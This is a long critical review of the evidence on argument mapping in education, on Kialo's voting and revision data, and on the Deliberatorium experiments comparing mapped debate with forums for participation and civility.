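The 0.71 and van Gelder's 0.7 are in different units. The 0.71 is the seminar group's lead of about 2.1 questions divided by the spread of the students' gains, which was about 2.9 questions. Van Gelder divides by the spread of the scores themselves, which was 4.1 questions at the Princeton pre-test, so the lead is about 0.5 in his units. The seminar group had also started about 1.5 questions behind the controls, and students who started lower tended to gain more. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues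 put the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions, with an interval from 0.67 to 2.34. That is a little under 0.4 in van Gelder's units, still a worthwhile result for one semester, especially as the LSAT passages were very different from the philosophy texts in the seminar.

In a separate comparison, one seminar class of 15 students and the students in a large introductory philosophy lecture course read the same texts for one unit and wrote essays on the same topics. A grader who knew neither the hypothesis nor who wrote the essays marked all 15 from the seminar and a random 44 from the lecture course. On a nine-point scale, the seminar essays scored higher for structure (6.7 against 5.3), accuracy in presenting the arguments (6.9 against 5.5) and understanding them (7.5 against 5.8). The combined difference was d = 0.87, with a wide interval (0.26 to 1.48) because there were so few essays. Cullen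 and colleagues had no earlier essays from the two groups, so they couldn't tell how much better the seminar students already wrote. The seminar also had three instructors for its 15 students, so it would probably have produced better essays than a large lecture course even without argument diagrams.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of drawing maps from the effect of practising for ten hours a week with expert feedback, because none of the control students received training in argument analysis, with or without diagrams. The study shows that a course of this kind works better than ordinary study at Princeton.

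### How much depends on the test

Most earlier mapping studies used the CCTST, and Cullen and colleagues give several reasons to distrust it. Answers to its questions correlate weakly with one another, which suggests that the questions don't measure a single ability. The evidence that it measures critical thinking at all is poor. Its two forms aren't statistically equivalent, and some questions appear in both with trivial changes or none. The LSAT forms, by contrast, have high reliability (about 0.8 on a standard 0-to-1 index), and LSAT scores correlate well with later academic results.

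They also cite a 2013 report to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on studies in which students took both tests. The effects on the CCTST matched earlier results, but those on the LSAT questions were a third as large. If the same ratio held for van Gelder's whole pool, his effect of 0.7 would fall to a little over 0.2.

Cullen and colleagues say that nobody knows exactly why the tests disagree, though they suspect the poor quality of the CCTST. Its low reliability can't be the explanation by itself, because random error widens the spread of scores and so makes effect sizes smaller. Repeated questions are a more plausible cause, since a student who has spent a semester discussing arguments may do much better on a question she has seen before. Forms of unequal difficulty could also inflate the gains if everyone took the harder form first. Butchart and colleagues gave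 all their students form A first and form B at the end, so their gains may be too high or too low, but comparisons between their own courses should still be valid because every course used the same order.

The Princeton results are better than the 2013 results on the same kind of questions. Cullen and colleagues point to their course's use of real academic texts and detailed feedback. Both are plausible causes, and both are separate from the diagrams themselves.

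### Software that marks a student's map

Feedback is the most demanding part of teaching a mapping course because marking maps takes time and expertise. Van Gelder notes that instructors who can do it well are scarce. Some teachers hand out model answers instead, but students often can't tell whether a difference between their map and the model is a mistake or another correct way to draw the argument.

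Butchart and colleagues wrote a program to mark the maps. A lecturer first pastes in a short text and records which parts are the conclusion, the premises and the words, such as "since", that signal a premise. The student then highlights a sentence and clicks a button to say what role it plays. The program immediately shows a green tick if the answer matches the lecturer's and a red cross if it doesn't. A row of boxes shows how many parts remain. Buttons switch off when they no longer apply. For example, the conclusion button stops working after the student has found the conclusion, because an argument has only one.

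In one exercise, the student has correctly marked "Wealth is the basis of political power" as a premise. The text also says that true democracy depends on an equal distribution of power. The student places this second claim under the first, as a reason to believe it, and the program marks it wrong with a cross. The two claims are linked premises, so they belong side by side under the conclusion, and the program gives a tick when the student moves the second claim there. For unstated premises, the student picks from a multiple-choice list.

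This checker compares a student's map with an answer that a lecturer has already worked out. It is fast and cheap, and its results don't depend on who the student is. But it can't check an argument that no expert has mapped, and it doesn't assess whether the argument is any good, so a correct map of a silly argument gets full marks. Every claim has to be a complete sentence in an unbroken stretch of text, the maps can't include objections, and students can't rephrase anything. A lecturer needs a few hours to prepare a set of eight to ten exercises.

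Butchart and colleagues also suggested letting students rate premises and conclusions, with the program enforcing consistency between the ratings. One proposed rule is that a conclusion can't be more acceptable than the premises that support it. This rule would be wrong for any conclusion supported by independent reasons. For example, if two separate instruments each give a fairly reliable sign of cracks in a bridge, the claim that the bridge has cracks deserves more confidence than either reading does alone.

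### Maps, or practice with feedback?

Butchart and colleagues taught five versions of one critical-thinking course at Monash between 2004 and 2006, keeping the structure and content as similar as they could. The gains on the CCTST were:

| Version of the course | Students | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping with automatic marking | 43 | 0.45 |
| Peer instruction, no maps | 40 | 0.40 |
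| Mapping in Reason!Able, no automatic marking | 41 | 0.22 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 |
| Exercises in open-minded thinking | 49 | 0.14 |

Butchart and colleagues found that argument mapping with automatic marking did about twice as well as the standard course, while mapping without it did no better. Peer instruction, which used no diagrams, did nearly as well as automatically marked mapping. In peer instruction, the lecturer stops to ask a multiple-choice question and students vote with flash cards. If the votes are split, students spend a minute or two trying to convince a neighbour before voting again. When the researchers measured gains as a share of the points each student had left to gain, peer instruction came out ahead, at 17% against 14% for automatically marked mapping.

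The Monash results suggest that students learn from quick correction, and that mapping is one of several ways to provide it. A result from McMaster University in Canada supports this. Students there gained 0.49 on the same test in a course whose software consisted mostly of quizzes, with only a few simple mapping exercises. But the Monash samples were small, and students weren't randomly assigned, since each version ran in a different semester. Butchart and colleagues say they can draw no reliable inference from the differences between versions.

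They also tried to explain why their best result was only about half of Melbourne's gain of 0.8. They suggested that Reason!Able is more flexible, since students can type their own text and move boxes around, but in their own table Reason!Able produced a gain of only 0.22 at Monash. Their other suggestions fit better. Melbourne students mapped in pairs and for about ten hours, compared with five to seven for the Monash students who used the automatic marker. Melbourne students who practised more also gained more, but the correlation was 0.31, so practice time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in gains. Some of that correlation may also reflect keener students practising more.

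Controlled experiments with groups give mapping less support. Clearing House Unterricht, a German review service for research on teaching, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer in *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students' argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?* (2023). The meta-analysis covers twelve experiments in which 1,235 school and university students argued with each other through a computer. Compared with no special support, argument maps improved the quality of argument by an effect size of 0.17, which wasn't statistically significant. Scripts, which tell each student what to do next (who starts, or which part of the argument to fill in), improved it by 0.91. Only two of the experiments tested maps, and the difference between maps and scripts wasn't significant either, so this is weak evidence against mapping, and it doesn't test a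 semester of individual practice.

In the same meta-analysis, the effect was largest, at 0.79, when researchers tested students' knowledge of what a good argument is. It was 0.40, in two studies, when researchers judged whether what students said was plausible and correct. The effect on knowledge of the subject under discussion was zero. Students can evidently learn the parts of an argument without learning much about whether a given argument is right.

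### The state of the evidence since 2018

In 2018 Cullen and colleagues said they were running laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of the diagrams. Beginners would learn argument analysis from either diagrams or prose. They would then answer questions about the structure of short texts, with one group seeing a diagram of each argument and the other a matching verbal description. This design removes the difference in teaching, which is the main weakness of the Princeton study. However, a positive result would mostly show that diagrams help people while they are looking at them, and would leave open whether the skill lasts without them.

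The broadest survey of later work is Chang, Lin and Hwang's *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education. They classed 34 of the studies as quasi-experimental, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. They found few large controlled experiments. They concluded that mapping is likely to be effective in "limited controlled pedagogical contexts", but that small samples and inconsistent methods make it hard to generalise.

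The figure of 34 doesn't show how many randomised trials there are. *Charting the Field* sorts studies into case studies, qualitative studies, quantitative studies and mixed methods, and it equates "quantitative" with "quasi-experimental". A randomised experiment would therefore have gone into the same category as a comparison of two existing classes. The search also ended in February 2024, and it left out the term "argument diagram" because early test searches with it returned few relevant results.

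The studies' outcome measures are at least as much of a problem as how students were assigned. Fifteen studies used achievement tests, which ranged from the CCTST to course grades. Seven used essays, and fourteen combined several measures. Nine used the argument maps that students produced, so their results may show only that practice in drawing maps makes people better at drawing them. Fewer than half of the 45 studies aimed to teach reasoning or argumentation. The most common purpose, in 21, was to help students plan essays or understand and remember what they read.

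For memory, the review describes a direct comparison with prose. In studies by Dwyer and colleagues from 2010 and 2013, students who built argument maps or hierarchical outlines recalled more than students who only summarised the text. An outline has the same levels as a map but no boxes or arrows, so the benefit seems to come from working out the structure.

Some newer studies have the same weaknesses as older ones. In *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, Crudele and Raffaghelli tested a single group of Italian university students three times over four days. They report improvement from the first test to the last, but without a comparison group they can't tell how much of it came from taking similar tests repeatedly. In *Gotcha! Enhancing Argumentation as a Basis for Critical Thinking* (2025), a later study of mapping combined with ChatGPT, they say only that mapping "seems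 to support text comprehension".

### What a better test score says about a map

A demanding course built around argument mapping probably makes students better at analysing short arguments. The Princeton study is the best evidence for this, and the gain is likely smaller than van Gelder's headline figure. Nobody has shown that the diagrams themselves produce the gain, rather than the hours of practice and the feedback.

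A gain of this kind is evidence about the student rather than about the map as a checking tool. Testing the map would require giving people sound and flawed arguments, some as maps and some as prose, and counting how often they accepted the flawed ones. The course studies used other measures. LSAT questions are based on paragraph-long passages written so that one answer is best. Princeton's essay grader scored how well students structured their essays and how well they understood and presented the arguments, so a student could score highly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

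In the seminar, instructors had to check the maps themselves. Cullen and colleagues list the errors that instructors commonly corrected: treating a premise as support for another premise, drawing linked premises as independent reasons, adding unnecessary premises and leaving out important assumptions. Students made these errors even though they attended a highly selective university, had chosen the course and spent hours on each problem set. Their maps became reliable, to the extent that they did, because an expert who had read the same text told them what was wrong.

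## What do votes on structured debate sites measure?

On debate sites, many participants build one map together, with no instructor to correct it. Moderators tidy the map, and votes show which claims the participants find strong. Kialo works this way, and researchers have studied both the votes and the editing in its public debates.

### How a Kialo debate grows

A discussion usually starts with one thesis, such as "The town should replace its bridge this year". Participants add claims for or against it, then claims for or against those, with no limit on depth. A discussion can also start with several rival theses, which would suit the council's choice between the bridge and the school. In a seminar described in *Revolutionizing Teaching and Research with a Structured Debate Platform* (Chaudoin, Shapiro and Tingley, 2017), 15 students in two teams wrote 122 claims in a week on whether development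 aid harms international security.

Kialo told critics on the web forum LessWrong that users needed an invitation from a discussion's creators to write in it. Anyone else could only suggest claims for the admins to accept, which kept trolls out. The software flags claims that look redundant, and moderators can link a claim to several places in the tree to avoid repeating it. Users can also suggest better wording for other people's claims, subject to a moderator's approval.

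The tree is simpler than a map in Rationale. Every claim below the thesis either supports or opposes the one claim above it, so users can't draw linked premises. "An inspection found cracks" and "The town should replace a cracked bridge" would appear as two separate pros. In a thread about *Kialo*, a LessWrong user made the related complaint that the tree has no good place to say that C supports B in general but not in the special case that matters for A. Users can dispute a claim's relevance only by writing a comment or giving the claim a low vote.

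### What a vote says and what the site shows

An impact vote rates, from 0 to 4, how strongly a claim bears on the claim above it. *About Voting*, the help page for Kialo's classroom version, Kialo Edu, gives the formula "Impact = Veracity + Relevance". It describes veracity as how persuasive or truthful the voter finds the claim, and asks voters to set aside their own position.

The formula can't be meant literally. If impact were a sum, a true but irrelevant claim would get half the maximum score, but the same page says such claims have little impact. Multiplying truth by relevance would be closer to the intention. Either way, each voter gives only one number, so a low score doesn't show readers whether people thought the claim was false or irrelevant. Someone who doubts the inspection report and someone who thinks cracked bridges should be repaired might both give the report a 1.

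Kialo averages the votes on each claim and shows the result as a row of four bars. A gauge beneath them is full once ten people have voted. Each score depends only on the votes for that claim. If somebody refutes an objection that an instrument was faulty, a formal argumentation framework immediately recalculates which arguments stand, but on Kialo the objection keeps its score until somebody votes differently.

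A menu called Perspectives shows the votes of one group or person at a time, such as everyone who supports the thesis. Kialo Edu also lets students vote again in an invented role, for instance as a nutritionist in a debate about a junk food tax, without changing their own votes.

On Kialo Edu, voting is off in new discussions until an owner or admin turns it on, and by default everyone can see how others voted. Teachers can hide the votes so that students don't follow the crowd or exaggerate their own votes to offset ones they dislike. Kialo Edu last revised these instructions in January 2025. *Learning From Revisions* (Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth, 2021) collected all 1,628 debates on the public Kialo site up to June 2020, which contained about 124,000 distinct claims.

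### The same claim before two audiences

Suppose ten people vote on a claim that supports the thesis. Eight of them accept the thesis and rate the claim 4, and two reject the thesis and rate the claim 1. The mean is

(8 × 4 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 3.4

If two voters accept the thesis and eight reject it, the mean is

(2 × 4 + 8 × 1) / 10 = 1.6

The claim has the same wording, evidence and place in the tree both times. If p is the share of voters who accept the thesis, the mean score is 1 + 3p, so in this example the score depends only on p.

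An equally good objection to the thesis would get the opposite scores, 1.6 from the first audience and 3.4 from the second. A newcomer to the first debate would see a strong pro next to a weak con and might conclude that the thesis had the better arguments, even though the scores show only that most voters already agreed with it.

The scores are more useful for comparing two claims on the same side. If the same ten people rate a second pro, and the two opponents give it a 2 instead of a 1, its mean is 3.6 and it correctly ranks above the first. This works only if the same people, or the same mix of people, vote on both claims.

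Perspectives solves part of the problem. Whatever the mix of voters, it shows that supporters gave the claim a 4 and opponents a 1, which is more informative than either average. Averaging the two groups' scores would remove the effect of the mix, giving 2.5 for both audiences, but it would also give two cranks as much weight as eight well-informed people. Readers can use Perspectives to see who disagrees with whom, but they still have to work out who is right.

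The example assumes that people rate claims on their own side more highly. Kialo Edu evidently expects this, since it suggests that teachers use Perspectives to show classes how votes may follow people's feelings about the thesis. That doesn't show how strong the tendency is on the public site, and the main study of the votes didn't use the voters' own opinions.

### What predicts the votes

Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2020) collected 47,219 claims on 741 topics, with 241,884 votes, for *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*. Voters were fairly generous, with 46% of the votes in the top two categories and 29% in the bottom two.

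About 59% of the claims had fewer than three votes, and only one in five had the ten needed to fill the gauge. If a claim has three votes, one person switching from 0 to 4 raises the mean by 1.3 points.

Voters also disagreed a lot. Durmus and colleagues looked at the roughly 15,000 claims with at least five votes. Only 29% of these claims had a rating that more than 60% of their voters chose. Merging the top two ratings into one class and the bottom two into another, which left three classes, raised the figure to 49%.

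They then trained models to predict the class, using only claims that passed the 60% threshold. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that reflects both false alarms and misses, averaged over the three classes. Always guessing the most common class scored 25. A model using only features of the claim's language, such as word choice, readability and sentiment, scored 35, and one using only the votes on the parent claim scored 47. The language model BERT scored 52 from the claim's text alone and 56, the best result, when also given the three claims above it.

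So context affects votes, which agrees with the observation by Durmus and colleagues that the same claim can get different votes in different places. One would hope for this if people vote on relevance. Claims under highly rated parents also tended to get high ratings, which is harder to explain. A claim's impact is supposed to be its effect on the claim directly above it, so a decisive objection to a silly claim deserves a 4. Perhaps people write better claims under parents they take seriously, or perhaps voters let their opinion of a whole branch affect how they rate each claim in it. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

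The threshold doesn't remove the effect of the audience either. In the ten-voter example, eight people agree on a rating in each audience, so the claim would pass with either one. Models trained on the first audience's votes would learn that the claim is impactful, and models trained on the second's would learn that it isn't. High agreement may mean that a claim is clearly good, or that nearly everyone who voted was on one side.

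*Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) reports that whether a claim supports or opposes its parent has little influence on its impact. Because a con beneath a con helps the thesis, this finding doesn't show whether voters are fair to both sides of the debate. The claim's discourse relation to the claims before it did matter, meaning how one statement connects to another, such as by giving a reason or drawing a contrast.

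### What the edits reveal

Kialo's editing history makes it possible to compare claims without relying on votes. When a moderator accepts a new version of a claim, the old and new versions make the same point on the same side of the same debate. Skitalinskaya and colleagues gathered 210,222 such pairs. To test whether later versions were better, two of the researchers judged 315 pairs and found an improvement in 93%, no effect in 3% and a decline in 2%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They presumably knew which version came later, which may have made their judgments somewhat more favorable to the later versions.

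Most of the improvements were modest. Of the edits with a stated reason, 92% clarified the claim, corrected spelling or grammar, or changed links. One typical edit changed "insure" to "ensure", and another added a source to a claim about Israeli arms sales. Skitalinskaya and colleagues conclude that the revisions mainly improve "the general form a well-phrased claim should have". Their method favours this conclusion, because they removed edits that changed the wording so much that the meaning had probably changed too. This would exclude most cases where someone realised a claim was wrong and replaced it with a different one.

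Adding or correcting a link correlated with better scores for cogency (0.65) and for whether the premises give enough support (0.62). A trained model was also most accurate on this kind of edit, picking the better version 89% of the time, compared with 70% for clarifications and 78% overall. But a link is easy to spot, and its source may be worthless. In its replies on LessWrong, Kialo gave links to pro-homeopathy sites as an example of sources that add nothing to a claim's truth.

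Knowing that one version of a claim is better than another doesn't show whether either is good enough. *To Revise or Not to Revise* (2023) makes this point and trains models to predict whether a claim needs revision at all. It warns that people revise claims differently depending on the topic. A claim on Kialo may be unedited because every reader was satisfied with it or because hardly anyone read it.

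### How far trained judges agree

Trained voters may agree about arguments more than untrained ones do. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues tested this in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017). They surveyed theories of argument quality and drew up 15 dimensions, including an overall score. The three main dimensions are cogency (acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises), effectiveness (success in persuading the audience) and reasonableness (contribution to resolving the issue).

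In a pilot, seven of the researchers scored 20 comments. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 at chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.22 on any dimension. They discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines, and three of them then scored 320 short arguments from debate sites on a scale from 1 to 3. All three considered 304 of the texts to be arguments. For each dimension, the researchers reported the alpha of whichever two annotators agreed most:

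| Dimension | Alpha, best pair | All three gave the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 44.1% |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 41.4% |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 42.1% |
| Cogency | 0.44 | 40.1% |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 29.3% |
| Rebuts foreseeable objections | 0.27 | 44.7% |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 42.8% |

Agreement was highest on overall quality and lowest on emotional appeal. The low alpha for rebutting objections matters more for checking reasoning, because leaving out an objection is one of the main ways an argument can mislead. The three annotators gave identical scores on this dimension more often than on any other, but mainly because most arguments rebutted nothing and got a 1, and alpha discounts that kind of agreement.

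Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three annotators agreed in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension. That is less impressive than it looks, since three people choosing randomly among three scores would produce a matching pair 78% of the time.

Annotators' scores for cogency (good logic) and effectiveness (persuasive power) correlated at 0.81, even though the two had separate definitions. This may be because good arguments persuade, or because an annotator's overall impression of an argument affects every score. Kialo voters are even less likely to separate the two, since the site's definition of veracity includes both.

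Simpler tasks haven't clearly improved agreement. In a project by Gretz and colleagues, described in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020), crowd workers said which arguments they would recommend to a friend for use in a speech. The average kappa was 0.12, which the researchers attributed to the subjectivity of the task. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) simplified the task less. For a collection of 5,285 arguments, it asked annotators for only four scores (overall quality and the three main dimensions) and turned the finer distinctions into questions to guide them. By contrast, the two judges of Kialo edits reached 0.75, probably because comparing two versions of one claim removes most of what people disagree about.

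Averaging many votes helps with some of this disagreement. If each vote were the claim's real strength plus an independent random error, the mean of ten votes would have an error about a third as large as a single vote's. But averaging can't remove a leaning that most voters share. An audience that is 80% in favour would give the claim in the earlier example a mean of 3.4 whether it had ten members or ten thousand.

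### Is the tree useful without the votes?

A defender of Kialo can accept nearly all of this and reply that votes are there to guide readers through a large debate, and that nobody should treat them as verdicts. Kialo's own statements mostly fit this view. It said on LessWrong that showing the average "isn't ideal" and that it aimed for a diversity of viewpoints, which includes engaging with bad claims that may be very popular. The classroom version turns votes off by default, which also suggests that the argument tree is the main product.

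The tree is useful even without votes because each reply sits directly beneath the claim it answers. A reader can quickly see which claims have objections and which objections are still unanswered, and can judge the arguments directly.

The votes are harder to defend even as a guide to what to read. A reader of the first debate who starts with the fullest bars will read the popular pro and may never reach the equally good con with a score of 1.6, which is the argument they most need to see. Switching to the opponents' votes would bring that con to the top, but the menu starts on the votes of all users, so the reader has to think of switching.

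Most of the evidence that Kialo offers for its usefulness concerns whether people like it. In *Kialo Edu Design Review and User Research*, a study for Kialo Edu, Reid and Ross (2023) of Johns Hopkins University interviewed 13 professors and course-design staff. All were new to the tool and spent 30 to 60 minutes on eight tasks, such as creating and sharing a discussion. They found it mostly easy to use, though some stumbled over terms like "thesis" and "claim". Reid and Ross also rated the tool highly for encouraging higher-order thinking, but they based this rating on a checklist and didn't test any students. These methods are reasonable for improving a design, but they can't show whether anyone who used the site reached a better conclusion.

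Kialo Edu also publishes a list of supporting research, much of it on argument mapping or classroom debate in general. According to the list, studies of Kialo itself reported that language students unanimously preferred it to ordinary forums, and that university students said they were more engaged and understood topics better. Kialo Edu also credits Chaudoin and colleagues with finding that students reach deeper understanding and critical thinking more quickly on the platform. Chaudoin and colleagues hope this is true, based on early experience in their own teaching, but they state that their paper, a set of research proposals, presents no results.

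## Do groups and analysts judge better with structured argument tools?

The researchers who studied Kialo observed existing debates, so they couldn't tell how the same people would have argued elsewhere. Finding out requires giving similar groups the same question but different tools. A few researchers have done this, and their results depend a good deal on what they measured.

Suppose half a town argues about the bridge for three weeks on an ordinary forum, and the other half on an argument map. Researchers could compare how much each half wrote (activity), how polite they were (civility), and how judges graded their arguments (rated quality). If engineers later took the bridge apart, researchers could also check which half had been right about the cracks (correct answers). A group can do well on the first three measures and badly on the last. For example, a lively and polite debate might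 convince everybody that a sound bridge is cracked, and judges who know no engineering might rate the reasoning highly.

### How the Deliberatorium works

Mark Klein of MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence designed the Deliberatorium, a web tool for arguments among hundreds of people. It uses IBIS, the 1970s scheme of issues, positions and arguments. *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), an entry in Participedia's online catalogue of public participation projects, describes the tool's rules. A post can be an issue (a question to answer), an idea (a possible answer) or an argument for or against an idea or another argument. Each post makes one point, and each point appears only once on the map.

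Before adding anything, a user has to find the right place in the map and check that nobody has already made the point. The post then stays pending until a moderator certifies it, after which other users can rate and edit it. Moderators move misplaced posts, relabel a pro that is really a con, and write to the author when the problem is harder to fix.

Klein meant these rules to fix specific faults of forums, which order posts by time. This scatters arguments on the same topic, and people keep repeating the same points. They also tend to gather with those who agree with them and to make claims without evidence. A wiki sorts by topic, but people can edit out views they dislike, and the dispute then moves to a discussion page that has all the problems of a forum.

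Certification covers only the form of a post. If somebody invents a second inspection report and files it correctly as an argument for the bridge, the post meets every rule. Other users have to notice that the report doesn't exist, and the map helps them only by putting the claim where they will look for it.

### The experiment with Italian party supporters

In 2012 Klein and a team that included Paolo Spada and Raffaele Calabretta compared the Deliberatorium with a web forum. Calabretta had persuaded Insieme per il PD, an online community of supporters of Italy's Democratic Party, to debate electoral reform. Many Italians disliked the existing law because it gave voters little say over which candidates entered parliament. *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* (Calabretta 2012) describes the experiment as, to the researchers' knowledge, the first evaluation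 of large-scale argument mapping to include a systematic comparison with a web forum.

The researchers sorted 640 enrolled people into blocks with similar characteristics, then randomly assigned the people within each block to four groups of 160 (block randomisation). Two groups used a forum and two used the map, with similar interfaces. All four groups were asked which electoral law Italy should adopt, what else people should ask about the electoral system, and what the community should debate in future. They discussed these questions for three weeks, then spent a week voting on the preferred law. Graduate students who already knew argument mapping moderated the maps, while the forum moderators only kept out spam and abuse.

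Of the 640, 373 logged in at least once (58%) and 194 wrote at least one post (30%). That is far above the usual rule of thumb for websites, under which about 1% of users create content. The researchers credited the controversial topic, the media coverage and the novelty. The main outcomes, which come from Participedia and from the abstracts of two later articles by the team, were these:

| Outcome | Forum | Map |
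|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Arguments per idea | less than half the map's figure | more than twice the forum's figure |
| Viewing and rating of others' posts | less | more |
| Users' view of the collaboration | better | worse |
| Moderation | 3 hours | 42 hours |
| Turning the discussion into a map afterwards | 160 hours | not needed |

The team's reports on activity seem to conflict. Spada, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, concluded that the structure of the discussion didn't significantly change how many people stayed or how active they were. Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate*, found that the forum produced more activity and more ideas. The reports probably differ because activity covers several things. Forum users contributed more ideas,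 while map users viewed and rated more of what others wrote. Participedia suggests that single-point posts are easier to rate, which makes sense because a reader can agree that voters should choose their own candidates without endorsing three other claims in the same message.

The researchers had expected the map's extra work to drive people away. It didn't, but users thought the collaboration went better on the ordinary forum. Because the study compared two groups from the same community, each using a different tool, it tempers reports that students liked Kialo. Whether people enjoy a discussion may have little to do with how well they reason in it.

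### Did the map improve the reasoning?

The rule that each idea appears only once on the map would raise the number of arguments per idea even if map and forum users had exactly the same thoughts, though the higher number may also reflect deeper reasoning. If four people want to return to the previous electoral law and each gives a different reason, a researcher could count four ideas with one argument each on a forum, while the map would show one idea with four arguments. *Reply structure and participation in online conversations enabled by argumentation platforms* (Quinto, 2020) reports that the forum did generate more redundant ideas, so redundancy probably explains part of the forum's lead in ideas and part of its deficit in arguments per idea.

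The forum may even have produced more arguments in total, since it had 3.7 times as many ideas as the map. That would be true if it had more than about 27% as many arguments per idea as the map, and "less than half" could be above or below that threshold.

Removing repetition still helps readers, who can see the four reasons for the old law in one place. The map may also have changed who talked to whom. Quinto found that the forum had more highly central speakers, meaning people through whom a large share of the replies ran, while the map encouraged users to link subgroups that would otherwise have had little contact. Iandoli and colleagues found fewer self-referential arguments on the map, so people presumably spent less time replying to themselves. A group is more likely to hear objections in a conversation like this. But all these measures describe the pattern of the discussion and don't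 show whether the arguments were good.

Which tool takes less time depends on whether the organisers want a map at the end. If they do, the forum takes 163 hours and the Deliberatorium 42, mainly because the Deliberatorium had fewer ideas to process. The forum took about 34 minutes for each of its 290 ideas and the Deliberatorium about 32, so moderators spent roughly as long on each idea as researchers did when they sorted the forum posts afterwards. Having fewer ideas is a loss unless the missing ones were repeats. If the organisers don't want a map, the forum takes only 3 hours.

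Most of the 42 hours fell in the first week, after which users made fewer mistakes, so a longer debate might need proportionally less help. The researchers advised that mapping suits groups of hundreds, where ideas are plentiful and sustained argument is rare, and that small groups trying to brainstorm may be better off without it. *Reason against the machine* (2022), a review of 85 publications on the design of online deliberation, cites Klein's estimate that a platform needs one human moderator for every 20 users. At that rate, the roughly 5,000 members of the Insieme per il PD Facebook page would need 250 moderators.

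Moderators can also introduce errors. Participedia raises the possibility that a moderator with strong views on a subject will place a post where its author didn't intend. On a map, this could change the post's meaning. For example, if someone writes that small parties would lose seats under a proposed law, a moderator who dislikes small parties might file this as a pro when the author meant it as a con.

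The experiment also provides less evidence than one might expect from 640 participants. People in a discussion respond to each other, so one energetic member can raise the number of ideas for a whole group. For outcomes like that, the experiment has only four data points, one for each group. Even if both forum groups produced more ideas than both map groups, chance alone would give that result one time in six, because there are six ways to pick two groups out of four. Chance is a less likely explanation for a gap as wide as 290 to 78, but testing the smaller differences would require more groups. The participants were also supporters of one party, two-thirds were men, and 58% had studied beyond high school, compared with 33% of Italians. People who disagree more deeply might have used the map quite differently.

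The experiment didn't measure whether participants answered questions correctly. Although the choice of an electoral law can't be marked right or wrong, some questions in the debate had correct answers. The researchers could have asked both groups, before and after the debate, how a proposed law would have divided the seats at the last election, and checked their answers against the calculation. Without such a test, the experiment can't show whether the people who used the map understood electoral systems any better than those who used the forum.

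### Recording decisions in software teams

In the Italian experiment, researchers either had moderators build the map during the debate or reconstructed it later. Software designers faced the same choice in the 1980s, when they began to record the reasons for their decisions. Jeff Conklin, who had helped to put IBIS on a computer screen, worked with K. C. Burgess Yakemovic on its use at the computer company NCR. Their 1991 paper, *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale*, takes the first approach, in which a team writes down issues, positions and arguments as the discussion goes along. The alternative is to lay out the possible designs and the reasons for choosing among them as a finished structure, regardless of the order in which people thought of them.

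A team choosing how a program should store customer records might log the issue, two proposed formats, and the argument that one of them fails when two people edit a record at once. A programmer who wants to switch to that format a year later can look up why the team rejected it. The log is useful even if the team would have made the same choice without it.

Testing whether the log improves the choice is harder, because teams rarely build the same program twice, once with a log and once without. But unlike choices about electoral reform, some software design decisions turn out to be plainly wrong, whatever anyone thought of the arguments. For example, a program may corrupt records when two people edit at once. A company with many similar projects could assign some of them to keep logs, then compare how many design errors surfaced after release in projects with and without logs. This would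 measure correctness in ordinary work, but it would need many projects, since the number of errors also depends on the size of the program and the skill of the team.

### Are structured discussions more civil?

*The Medium is the Message* describes Klein's later experiment on civility in the Deliberatorium. More than 800 people, recruited through social media advertisements, discussed eight New York Times articles on subjects that included parents who hesitate to vaccinate their children and the return of ISIS members to their home countries. Half of the participants used a forum and half used the Deliberatorium, whose maps by then also had a place for criteria, such as cost, that a good answer should meet. The discussions ran for two weeks without moderators. The software gave users hints about what kind of post to write but didn't enforce the rules, and over 80% of the participants followed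 the rules.

Google's Perspective program then scored every post from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave the discussion. The 915 forum posts averaged 0.19 and the 812 map posts 0.14, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Posts that scored above 0.3 were twice as common on the forum as on the map.

Klein attributes the result to competition for attention. On a forum, new posts push older ones out of sight, and extreme posts are more likely to get noticed. Others respond by being more extreme themselves, and the discussion gets worse. On a map, a post stays next to the other points on its topic however many posts come later, so users gain more by writing something others will rate highly than by being extreme.

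This account is plausible, but differences in who chose to post could explain the figures equally well. Klein calls the study a randomised controlled trial and says he matched the two halves as far as possible by age, gender and country of origin. Even if both halves contained the same mix of people, the scores are averages over posts, so they also depend on who in each half chose to write. Participants were unpaid and could stop at any time, and angry people may be less willing to look for the right branch of a map before they vent.

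Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Say that out of every 100 forum posts, 80 are mild and score 0.09, and 20 are harsh and score 0.59. The average is

(80 × 0.09 + 20 × 0.59) / 100 = 0.19

Now suppose that on the map 11 of the harsh posts never appear, because their authors give up, and nobody else writes any differently. The average is

(80 × 0.09 + 9 × 0.59) / 89 = 0.14

In this example, harsh posts fall from 20% to about 10% of the total, and the map has 11% fewer posts than the forum. The real experiment had the same 11% gap, with 812 posts on the map and 915 on the forum. Every reported difference could therefore come from a few angry people who stopped posting, with no one becoming more polite.

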